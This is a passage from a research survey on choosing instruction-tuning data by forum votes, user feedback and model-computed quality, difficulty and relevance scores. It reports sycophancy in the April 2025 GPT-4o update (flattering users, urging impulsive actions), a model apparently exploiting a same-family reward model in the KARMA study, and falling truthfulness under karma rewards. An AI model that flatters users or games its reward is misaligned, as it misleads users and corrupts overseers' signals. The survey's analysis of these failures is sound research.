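Votes also depend on who is reading. Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *COMPO* that the same two comments would receive very different votes in r/askliberal and r/Conservative. They trained reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a response, with and without the name of the community. Including the name raised accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points for science communities and 1.2 points for communities about gender and sexuality, probably because the models could already infer much of the same information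 from the question. Even with the name, the models picked the comment with more votes only 64 to 66% of the time.

Acceptance has an advantage over votes because the asker can often try the answer, while most voters can't. But acceptance reflects only one person's judgment, and a better answer may arrive after the asker has stopped looking.

Moderators' decisions are harder to use as a signal because removed posts usually never reach the dataset, but moderation still affects what the votes mean. The Stanford card warns that the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one, but makes an exception for r/AskHistorians, where heavy moderation enforces the expectation that commenters cite sources. A developer who sees only the surviving posts may credit voting for quality that is due to moderation.

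### Correcting for audience and posting time

The simplest correction is a minimum score. The Stanford dataset includes only posts with a score of at least 10 and comments with a score of at least 2. Zhou and colleagues required at least 10 for LIMA's Stack Exchange answers, and OpenAI used a similar rule to choose the web pages in GPT-2's training text. A minimum removes posts that readers disliked, but it also removes good answers that few people saw. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Stack Exchange posts have a single reply and that most replies receive fewer than 10 upvotes. A threshold of 10 therefore selects for popular questions as well as good answers.

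Another correction compresses the votes, so that an answer with 1,000 doesn't count as 100 times better than one with 10. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives a Stack Exchange answer with v votes the score

$$s = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } v < 0 \\ \mathrm{round}\big(\log_2(1+v)\big) + a & \text{if } v \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

where a is 1 if the asker accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Each extra point requires roughly twice as many votes, so acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes. Wang, Lin and colleagues instead count acceptance as one additional upvote, which makes almost no difference to a popular answer.

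Small changes to the formula can matter too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) assigns −1 to any answer with zero votes or fewer, even if it was accepted. An accepted answer that nobody voted on therefore gets −1 instead of the 1 it would get under the original rule. This case is common because many Stack Exchange replies have no upvotes.

Neither version allows for posting time. The Stanford dataset compares only comments on the same post, and records a preference for comment A over comment B only if A came later and still scored higher:

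$$A \succ B \quad \text{if} \quad t_A > t_B \ \text{ and } \ s_A > s_B$$

Here t is the posting time and s is the score. (One line of the data card states the time condition backwards, but the rest of the card makes the intention clear.) The dataset excludes pairs in which the earlier comment has the higher score, since that comment may have scored higher only because it was posted first.

A fourth method, from Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, judges a Reddit comment by the score of its parent, the comment or post it replies to. A comment counts as "rewarding" if

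$$s \ge 0.4 \times s_{\text{parent}}$$

This adjusts for the size of the audience, because a busy thread tends to raise both scores.

Suppose a question with 35 votes has four answers.

| Answer | Posted after | Votes | Accepted | Log score | At least 40% of the question's votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 minutes | 40 | No | 5 | Yes |
| B | 1 hour | 12 | Yes | 5 | No |
| C | 5 hours | 15 | No | 4 | Yes |
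| D | 2 days | 0 | No | 0 | No |

The rules rank B and C differently. The log score puts B higher because the asker accepted it. The posting-time rule puts C higher because it got more votes despite being posted four hours later, and the 40% rule also puts C higher. The posting-time rule keeps only this pair out of the six possible. A may well be the best answer, but we can't tell from its votes how many it got because it was posted first.

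A developer could also require a clear margin between the two scores. The Stanford card recommends using pairs whose winner has at least twice the loser's score. For a cooking community, a model trained only on such pairs, with at most five from each post, predicted close and moderately close votes better than one trained on everything. This is a small example of less data working better, although the limit on pairs per post may have contributed.

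Wang, Lin and colleagues found no such benefit on Stack Exchange. They trained separate models on pairs whose scores differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, or 11 or more votes. Moving from the smallest gap to the largest raised accuracy on one benchmark from 79.9% to 85.2% but lowered it on another from 75.2% to 71.1%. These results aren't directly comparable with the Stanford result. The Stanford model was tested on predicting more votes from the same community, where a clear margin would naturally help, while the Stack Exchange models were tested on unrelated benchmarks.

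### How much votes reveal about quality

The source of the votes seems to matter more than the size of the margin. Wang, Lin and colleagues collected 800,000 pairs from each of three sites and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. They then tested how well each trained model could choose the response that chatbot users had preferred, the response with the correct answer, and the better response in RewardBench, a mixed set of chat, reasoning and safety questions.

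| Source of votes | Users' preferences | Correct answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

Training on Reddit votes made the model little better than chance (50%) at predicting which of two responses chatbot users prefer. Stack Exchange votes did best on all three tests, and votes from its mathematics site alone did almost as well, so subject matter can't explain much of the advantage. A more likely cause is the site's norms and moderation, which encourage people to vote for useful answers whatever the subject. Reddit votes seem to transfer less well between communities. According to the Stanford card, a model trained on cooking questions will do badly on questions about cars.

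Longer replies on Stack Exchange also get somewhat more upvotes, perhaps because their writers put more work into them. A model trained on these votes exaggerates the preference for length at first. Early in training, Wang, Lin and colleagues' model was right 82% of the time when the longer reply had more upvotes and 57% of the time when the shorter one did. With more data, accuracy on the second group rose slowly, with no loss on the first. A filter trained on a small set of votes may therefore select mostly for length.

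With enough data, models learn something about correctness from votes. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. All of them got steadily better at rejecting responses with planted factual errors. On questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, the largest model improved consistently, but the smallest did not improve on any test. A small model may be unable to extract the information about correctness that votes contain.

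A model trained on votes may also fail to learn that answers should be relevant. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), a model trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes scored irrelevant answers to related questions above model-written answers based on relevant evidence. Voters compare replies to the same question, so the training pairs contain few plainly off-topic replies for the model to learn from. More data may also reduce this problem, since Wang, Lin and colleagues' models became better at rejecting off-topic responses as their training data grew.

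### KARMA: training on Reddit's approval

Predicting votes is useful only if the prediction leads to a better assistant. Scott and Roberts tested this with about 400,000 comments on 80,000 Reddit posts from 14,000 communities. They removed explicit, non-English and non-text material, and kept only posts with several substantive responses.

They labelled each comment with the 40% rule and trained a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict the label from the post, the parent comment and neighbouring replies. They withheld the community's name, the author and the posting time. The model's accuracy on new comments was 0.708. It would rank a random rewarding comment above a random unrewarding one about 75% of the time.

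The labels are crude. A Reddit comment starts with a score of 1, so if nobody votes on a comment or its parent, the comment has 100% of its parent's score and counts as rewarding under a literal reading of the rule. One published example labeled as rewarding is a neat line that offers no evidence. It answers a post asking why people are so incurious with "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning."

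Scott and Roberts then trained six other models by reinforcement learning, with predicted karma as the reward. In the chat condition, the prompts came from UltraChat, a curated collection of chatbot conversations, so the models never saw Reddit text. In the Reddit condition, the prompts were Reddit conversations. Each cell below gives the scores before training, after the chat condition and after the Reddit condition.

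| Model | Humour (higher is better) | Toxicity (lower is better) | Sycophancy (lower is better) | Truthfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.498 / 0.514 / 0.527 | 0.058 / 0.041 / 0.070 | 0.482 / 0.383 / 0.182 | −23.3 / −34.6 / −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.512 / 0.528 / 0.535 | 0.068 / 0.038 / 0.078 | 0.470 / 0.355 / 0.210 | −21.6 / −35.1 / −38.4 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.509 / 0.512 / 0.516 | 0.069 / 0.070 / 0.093 | 0.998 / 1.011 / 1.103 | −23.0 / −36.2 / −31.0 |
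| Pythia-70M | 0.489 / 0.500 / 0.500 | 0.095 / 0.061 / 0.028 | 0.001 / −0.011 / 0.003 | −17.5 / −19.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.500 / 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.071 / 0.053 / 0.037 | −0.002 / −0.012 / 0.003 | −23.2 / −37.4 / −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.499 / 0.510 / 0.515 | 0.078 / 0.039 / 0.057 | −0.003 / −0.010 / 0.002 | −26.8 / −34.9 / −21.0 |

Humour recognition improved in every model. The gains were tiny, though Scott and Roberts report them as statistically significant. The best model ended at 0.535 on a test where guessing would score about 0.5.

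In the chat condition, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users whatever they say) both fell in five of the six models, all except LLaMA-8B. With only six models, the drop in sycophancy wasn't significant. Scott and Roberts suspect that the reward was easier for LLaMA-8B to exploit because it belongs to the same family as the reward model. In the Reddit condition, toxicity fell in the three Pythia models and rose in the other three.

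The most important result is that truthfulness fell in all six models in the chat condition, even though those models had no direct exposure to Reddit text. Scott and Roberts measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most one percentage point, so lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the result. Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward signal is the problem, because replies that please a Reddit audience tend to be less accurate.

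That's plausible, but the evidence is less uniform than the paper's abstract suggests. In the Reddit condition, truthfulness rose in all three Pythia models. Two of them finished with nearly identical scores even though one is about 14 times the size of the other, which looks more like a quirk of training or measurement than a gain in honesty. The study also has no control run with a different reward, such as shuffled karma labels, so we can't tell how much of the decline would have happened with any training of this kind.

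Scott and Roberts trained a second reward model that, unlike the original, was given the community's name and the time of posting. It predicted karma better, ranking pairs correctly about 77% of the time, but training Falcon-1B with it gave worse results. The original reward model had cut Falcon's toxicity from 0.058 to 0.041 and its sycophancy from 0.482 to 0.383. The second raised them to 0.100 and 0.593, and humour fell below its starting level. This is probably because a model can predict a lot about karma from where and when someone posted, without learning much about the reply.

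Pythia-1B, the only other model in this comparison, had a slightly worse humour score with the better predictor, but its toxicity and sycophancy improved. Still, the Falcon result is a good reason not to choose a curation signal by how well it predicts votes. Filtering by predicted karma would probably do less damage than reinforcement learning, because a filter can only choose among replies that people wrote, but it would push the training data in the same direction.

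### Reactions in chat logs

Most people who are happy with a chatbot's reply don't say so. For *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labelled about 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classifies the same log differently, counting 26.5% of all user messages, or 36% of follow-ups, as renewed attempts that contain feedback. The category includes requests such as "give me 20 more make them creative", which may express dissatisfaction or just a wish for more. It accounts for 83% of user messages after the fifth turn. Much of the feedback therefore comes from long conversations, which overrepresent people who haven't yet got what they wanted.

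The study discards non-English chats, conversations of more than ten turns, and users who had fewer than three conversations or gave no meaningful feedback, as well as the heavy users and Midjourney prompts mentioned earlier. The model then rewrites each unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message, and is trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. A reward model trained on other preference data removes rewrites that are worse than the original, along with pairs that suggest a poor prompt.

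With these quality filters, the method improved results by 23.4 points on a test built from WildChat users and 17.7 points on standard chat benchmarks. Without them, the gains were 2.5 and 3.3 points. In a related comparison, user feedback accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, won 32.5% of comparisons with ChatGPT's replies on the WildChat test. Training on replies that the model rewrote without seeing any feedback raised this to 46.3%, and training on rewrites guided by feedback raised it to 52.0%.

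Ten human evaluators also preferred the feedback-trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons. The reported gain in reasoning, from 26.5% to 31.8%, is weaker evidence for learning from real reactions, because the feedback came from simulated users who pointed out steps that annotators had already marked as wrong.

Peng and colleagues used users' follow-up messages to train a reward model. They sorted these messages into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and treated a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive. They also moved some neutral replies into the positive group if the user had praised a reply to a similar message within two turns. Discarding the remaining neutral cases left 186,000 examples in English and Chinese.

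They also corrected 572 cases, only 0.3% of the data, in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. Without the correction, the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring helpful answers to harmless questions rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. It had largely learned to give low scores to refusals of any kind. The researchers verified the quality of the data by checking 100 random examples, which would probably have missed this problem.

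Peng and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the reward model to compare new replies that Llama wrote during training. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, was used. Comparing a fixed set of replies collected before training gave only 58.6. This result is relevant to data selection because a selected subset is also fixed in advance.

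Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, show that training on user logs can easily make a model worse. They discard every session without a follow-up, turn the remaining feedback into short rules (such as using less technical language), and drop sessions that yield no rule. The model then revises its replies to follow the rules. Ordinary training on these cleaned examples still did worse than no training in 10 of 16 comparisons across two models, four kinds of task and two training methods.

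Their own method, UNO, beat the untrained model on all four tasks for both models. It groups similar sessions and measures how far the users' rules differ from those the model would have produced. If the difference is small, UNO trains the model directly on the group and tests the result. Otherwise it trains a critic that comments on the model's drafts. Feedback that differs greatly from the model's own rules may be valuable or may be noise, and the critic lets the system use it without training the model on it directly. The main benchmark uses simulated users, but UNO also did better than the alternatives on real WildChat logs, as scored by Peng and colleagues' reward model.

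Variety among users also seems to help. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a model trained on data from 1,268 users was better than one trained on a similar amount of data from 10 users. Peng and colleagues found the same when they increased the number of users tenfold without changing the size of the dataset.

### The GPT-4o rollback

A well-known failure of user reactions as a training signal was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

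OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

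This account doesn't show that thumbs-up data alone caused the problem. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing "too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The testing failed because OpenAI's user trials shared the bias of the new training signal. They measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings and users' choices between replies. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users. A developer who relies on user ratings both to select examples and to evaluate the model would run the same risk.

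Forum votes may reward flattery somewhat less than thumbs-up ratings do, because the person who clicks thumbs-up is often the one being flattered, while most forum voters are reading a reply to someone else. This might be why karma training didn't generally increase sycophancy in Scott and Roberts's experiment, though their evidence is too weak to settle it. Forum replies can still flatter the whole community by telling it what it already believes.

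### Manipulated votes and AI-written posts

All these corrections depend on honest votes. A company can promote a product by creating accounts to recommend it and upvote the recommendation, and the usual formulas offer little protection. The Stanford dataset's minimum comment score of 2 requires only one net upvote. With the log score, three fake votes raise an unnoticed answer from 0 to 2 but don't change the score of an answer that already has 100 votes. Compressing the votes limits the influence of very popular posts but makes a few fake votes on obscure ones more effective, and most Stack Exchange replies are in the range where a few votes matter.

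The posting-time rule can make the problem worse, because a promotional comment that arrives late and quickly overtakes earlier replies looks just like a good answer that won despite its late start. Requiring the winner to have twice the loser's score doesn't help much if the loser has only three votes. Both the Stanford dataset and Kumar and colleagues limit the number of pairs per post. This keeps one thread from dominating the data, but a campaign can spread its comments over many threads.

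AI-written posts cause a different problem, because the votes on them may be sincere. Fluent text can mislead readers as easily as it misleads a filter for bad writing, and longer replies tend to attract more votes, which favours chatbot answers. Selecting the top-voted answers could then increase the share of AI-written text in the subset. Moderators can remove such posts if they recognise them, but a developer can't tell from votes alone whether a community was carefully moderated.

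The age of the data offers some protection against machine-written posts. The Stanford dataset contains only posts made before 2023, and the Reddit collection that Kumar and colleagues used dates from April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, so most of the text predates the widespread use of chatbots. For the same reason, results from these datasets can't show how well votes identify good human writing on today's forums.

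## Quality, difficulty and relevance scores computed by models

A model can score any text, including text that no reader has voted on. Quality scores estimate how good a response is, difficulty scores estimate how hard an example is for a model, and relevance scores estimate how closely an example matches a task the developer cares about.

### Grading with an LLM judge

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of every response in Alpaca from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples, out of 52,002, that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 preferred the answers of a model trained on this subset to those of models trained on all of Alpaca or on a random 9,000 examples. Three people also compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the subset model won 63, the full-data model won 33, and 64 were ties. But the full-data model scored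 higher on MMLU, 47.9 to 46.1.

Models trained on a random 3,000 or 6,000 of the 9,229 examples did worse than the model trained on all of them, so the gain probably came from removing bad examples rather than from having a small set. The filter removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole pool, and the subset model had no advantage in seven of 29 skills, including coding. The same filter kept 2,996 of the 15,000 human-written examples in Dolly, and GPT-4 again preferred the model trained on the subset.

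This method assumes that the judge model can grade answers accurately. A model that has learned a popular misconception will give high grades to answers that repeat it, and a model's knowledge can also be out of date. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a question about Donald Trump's gunshot injury in 2024. GPT-4 gave full marks to a response that denied he had been shot.

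When a judge grades one example at a time, its scores avoid the position bias described earlier but still depend on how the prompt is written. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that the same response can get a different score if the prompt lists the grading criteria in another order or labels the scores differently.

Judges differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four judges, and all but Skywork favoured longer responses. An overall figure for agreement with people can hide such differences, so a developer who picks a judge by that figure may not know which biases will shape the training set.

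### DS2 and the judge's mistakes

Pang and colleagues' method, DS2, tries to correct a judge's scores without any human labels. It estimates a score transition matrix T, whose entries are the probabilities of each kind of mistake:

$$T_{ij} = P(\text{judge gives score } j \mid \text{true score is } i)$$

For a perfect judge, the matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Nobody knows the true scores, so DS2 infers the matrix from how often similar examples get the same rating. It converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then finds the example's two nearest neighbours and assumes that all three have the same true score.

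The idea is easiest to follow with only two scores, pass and fail. Let g be the share of good examples, a the probability that the judge passes a good example, and b the probability that it passes a bad one. If the judge's mistakes on neighbouring examples are independent, then

$$\begin{aligned} P(\text{one passes}) &= g\,a + (1-g)\,b \\ P(\text{two neighbours pass}) &= g\,a^2 + (1-g)\,b^2 \\ P(\text{all three pass}) &= g\,a^3 + (1-g)\,b^3 \end{aligned}$$

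The developer can count everything on the left, which leaves three equations with three unknowns. If the three frequencies are 54%, 37.8% and 30.78%, the solution is g = 40%, a = 90% and b = 30%. (Swapping "good" and "bad" gives a second solution, which the developer can rule out by assuming that the judge does better than chance.) Of every 100 examples, the judge therefore passes 36 good ones and 18 bad ones, so a third of its passes are mistakes. DS2 would find the third of the passed examples whose scores agree least with their neighbours' scores and change them to match. The real system does the same with six scores. It also limits the number of corrections, because otherwise it would change many of the rare 5s to match neighbours with a score of 3, which is much more common.

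DS2's weakest assumption is that the judge's errors are independent. If a judge overrates long answers, it will probably overrate both a long example and its long neighbours. DS2 treats the agreement between their scores as evidence of accuracy, so it can correct erratic scoring but not a consistent bias.

The neighbours may also have different true scores. "15% of 100 is 15" and "15% of 100 is 20" would have similar embeddings, but only one is correct. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and argue that it matters less here because they have the judge rate rarity, complexity and informativeness. The drawback is that the judge is never asked whether the answer is right. They also report that neighbours' scores agree more after correction, but this is weak evidence that neighbours have the same true score, because the correction itself makes their scores agree.

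The test of DS2 used a pool of 300,000 examples from five datasets, including Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. After correcting the scores, DS2 kept the 10,000 highest-rated examples (3.3%), breaking ties in favour of unusual ones. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 46.5 | 30.1 |
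| Random 10,000 | 57.4 | 49.3 | 35.8 |
| All 300,000 | 57.7 | 50.6 | 38.0 |
| DS2 without correction, 10,000 | 60.2 | 51.5 | 36.1 |
| DS2, 10,000 | 61.4 | 52.0 | 36.6 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the selected 3.3% beat the full pool by 3.7 points, 1.2 of which came from correcting the scores. Two of the five benchmarks, TruthfulQA and a set of 200 mathematics questions, accounted for four fifths of the 3.7-point lead. For Llama-2-7B, the full pool did better. Pang and colleagues also tried two weaker judges, and data selected using the better one only matched the full pool on Llama-2-7B. The paper's claim that 3.3% of the data outperforms all of it therefore holds for two of the three base models.

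Between 60 and 70% of the examples DS2 selected came from WizardLM, a dataset generated with ChatGPT that made up a third of the pool. WizardLM's responses average 353 tokens, compared with 28 in FLAN v2, the other large source. Some of the gain may therefore come from picking a better dataset, which a developer could do without scoring individual examples.

### Three measures of difficulty

Difficulty scores need no judge. The simplest is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a response y to a prompt x:

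$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = e^{L(y \mid x)}, \qquad L(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Selecting for high perplexity assumes a model has the most to learn from text it predicts badly. But some text, such as a phone number or a list of surnames, is hard to predict regardless of the question it answers.

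Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to remove this effect with the instruction-following difficulty (IFD) ratio. It divides the loss on the response when the model has the instruction by the loss when it doesn't:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

The ratio is low when the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A ratio above 1 means that the instruction makes the response harder to predict, which suggests that the two don't match. Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained the model briefly on 1,000 varied examples to give it a basic ability to follow instructions. They then discarded examples that scored above 1 and kept those with the highest remaining scores. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects examples of code for designing hardware, also uses 1 as a cut-off to remove mismatched pairs.

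A model trained on 5% of Alpaca, chosen by IFD, won 49 of 100 human comparisons against the full-pool model and lost 26, although its MMLU score was lower (36.5 against 41.7). Models trained on examples chosen for the highest loss alone, rather than the highest IFD ratio, did much worse than the full-pool model. The examples with high IFD were mostly requests for stories, lists and explanations, while those with low IFD asked for a sentence to be edited or rewritten. The ratio may therefore partly measure how open-ended a task is, since a request for a story does little to help a model predict the exact words of the response.

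The learning percentage measures difficulty during training. Mekala, Nguyen and Shang (2024), in *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, define it as the share of the total fall in perplexity that happens in epoch i:

$$\mathrm{LP}(i) = \frac{P_{i-1} - P_i}{P_0 - P_n}$$

Here P_0 is the perplexity before training, P_i is the perplexity after epoch i, and n is the number of epochs. Models tend to learn easy examples first, so a low percentage in the first epoch marks an example as hard. Models trained on the hardest third of Alpaca or Dolly beat models trained on the full sets, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

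Computing this score requires training on the whole pool first, which defeats the purpose of selection unless a smaller model is used. Data selected with a 350-million-parameter model worked almost as well for training a 13-billion-parameter model as data selected with the larger model itself. Mekala and colleagues also replace the denominator with P_0, so computing the score takes only one epoch of training.

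The table gives invented figures for all three measures on four replies. The perplexities are for each reply with its question, before training and after one and three epochs.

| Reply | Loss without question | Loss with question | Perplexity: start, 1, 3 | IFD | LP(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and routine | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.23, 1.5, 1.2 | 0.40 | 71% |
| Correct and unusual | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.39, 6.0, 2.4 | 0.80 | 28% |
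| Wrong | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.95, 4.0, 1.5 | 0.80 | 28% |
| Meant for another question | 2.0 | 2.2 | 9.03, 7.5, 2.0 | 1.10 | 22% |

Perplexity and the learning percentage both rank the misplaced reply as the hardest, so keeping the hardest examples would select it first. Filtering by IFD excludes it, but the wrong reply gets the same IFD score as the unusual correct one. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) defines IFD as a ratio of perplexities instead of losses. Under that definition, the wrong reply would score 0.67 and the unusual correct one 0.61, so the wrong one would rank higher.

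A wrong answer scores as difficult because a model that has learned the right answer gives the wrong one a low probability. Chen and Mueller's filter, described earlier, discarded answers that disagreed with the model's own, whereas selecting for difficulty tends to keep them. Which rule works better depends on whether the model or the writer is more likely to be right. If experts wrote the text and the model is small, disagreement probably means the model can learn from the text. With a strong model and careless writers, it more often means the text is wrong.

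A high IFD can also be a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful, according to *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025). Forum replies could easily score high for this reason, because many answer something said elsewhere in the thread.

### Answer divergence

A difficulty score based on one reference answer can be high just because the model would have used another tone or format. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* avoids this by ignoring the reference answer. For each prompt, the model writes five answers at a high temperature, which makes its word choices more random. The method averages the model's internal activations over each answer and scales the result to length 1, giving five vectors v_1 to v_5 with mean μ. It then measures how far they spread and in how many directions:

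$$D = 1 - \lVert \mu \rVert^2, \qquad I = 1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_j \gamma_j}, \qquad s = 0.6\,D + 0.4\,I$$

The γs measure how much of the spread lies along each independent direction, and γ_1 is the largest. If all five answers are nearly the same, D is close to 0. If they differ in only one respect, I is close to 0. The method groups the prompts into 1,000 topic clusters and takes the highest-scoring prompts from each.

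If a model switches between exactly two answers to a prompt, the vectors form two tight groups on a single line, and I is close to 0 however far apart the groups are. Yet a good example might help with just such a prompt. Conversely, an open request for a poem could score high even if the model writes excellent poems.

Llama 3 averaged 50.85 over six benchmarks when trained on 10,000 examples chosen this way from a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, compared with 46.06 for random examples and 48.92 for examples chosen by IFD. But the result depends heavily on the settings. The study also reports seven variants with a different temperature, a different number of clusters, or only D or only I, and five of them did worse than random selection.

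The score never uses the stored response, so a wrong answer can't make an example look difficult or bad. For a pool of forum answers, this method would choose which questions to keep, and another filter would have to check the replies.

### Similarity to target examples

Relevance scores require the developer to supply some examples of the task, typically tens or hundreds. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, describe a simple method called RDS+:

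1. Run every pool example and every target example through the model that is to be trained.
2. Average the activations in the last layer over the tokens, with weights that depend on position. This gives one vector per example.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each target vector and each pool vector. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. Let each target in turn add its most similar example to the subset, and repeat until the subset is full.

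RDS+ selects examples for each target in turn, so that one target with many close matches doesn't fill the subset. When there are several tasks, it scores each pool example for each task by its highest similarity to any of that task's targets, then selects examples for each task in turn.

RDS+ is based on the assumption that examples with similar vectors teach similar things. It has no separate check for errors, so it can select an example that resembles a target in topic or layout but contains a wrong answer.

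LESS, by Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, instead estimates how training on an example would change the model's loss on the targets. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest, so training moves them the opposite way. If one small training step on example z has learning rate η, the loss on a target z′ changes by about

$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1}) - \ell(z';\theta_t) \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell(z;\theta_t),\, \nabla \ell(z';\theta_t)\rangle$$

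If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z also reduces the loss on z′. Suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradient for z′ is (3, 4). Training on an example with gradient (6, 8) reduces the loss on z′, one with (4, −3) has no effect on it, and one with (−3, −4) increases it.

An example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and this average tends to be smaller for long responses. A long response might have the gradient (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way as (6, 8) but has an inner product with the target of 5 instead of 50. Ranking by the inner product therefore favours short responses, and Xia and colleagues found that this markedly hurt the trained model. They use cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradients. The full procedure has four steps:

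1. Train the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save a copy after each. To save memory, freeze the model and train only a small set of added weights.
2. For each pool example and each saved copy, compute the update that the usual training algorithm, Adam, would make. Compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves angles.
3. Do the same with the target examples' gradients, and add up the cosine similarities over the saved copies, weighted by the learning rate.
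4. Train the final model on the highest-scoring 5% of the pool.

LESS scores examples using gradients, which depend on what the model has already learned, and therefore on training data that LESS has not yet chosen. Preliminary training on a random sample avoids this circularity, but the scores are then computed with a model trained on that sample rather than on the final subset.

LESS also scores each example separately, so a hundred copies of a useful example would all rank near the top. It selects examples to lower the loss on target responses, but a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers. In the LIMA experiment, the loss on held-out answers rose while the quality of the model's responses improved.

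RDS+ needs much less computation than LESS. Ivison and colleagues estimate that a model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to read a token and 6N to train on one. For RDS+, reading a pool of 5.8 million examples therefore takes about 97 times as much computation as training on 10,000 of them for two epochs, if the examples are of similar length. The vectors can be reused for other tasks, and a smaller model can compute them. LESS would have needed gradients for the whole pool three times, which is roughly nine times as much computation as RDS+ and more than the team had available.

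### Choosing human text by a model's preferences

As with length, a model that gives higher scores to its own style will select the human answers that most resemble a chatbot's, and a similar model used as a judge will then give higher scores to the model trained on them. *AlpaGasus* used ChatGPT to select the data and GPT-4 to judge the results, both OpenAI models, so the human comparisons are better evidence for that method than GPT-4's judgments.

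Pang and colleagues' results allow a rough test for this circularity, although the researchers don't present them that way. They had three models rate the pool, then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the 10,000 examples each model rated highest, using the uncorrected scores. GPT-4o-mini compared each copy's answers to 80 questions with those of a copy trained on the full pool. Ties count as half a win.

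| Model that rated the data | Benchmark average | Win rate, judged by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58.7 | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 74.4% |

The three subsets gave almost the same benchmark results, but GPT-4o-mini gave a clearly higher win rate to the model trained on its own selection. The pattern was similar with Mistral-7B as the base model, with win rates of 65.0%, 63.1% and 81.7%. GPT-4o-mini may be better at recognising examples that improve chat, and the test had only 80 questions. Still, a developer who saw only the win rates would probably overestimate how much better GPT-4o-mini's selection was.

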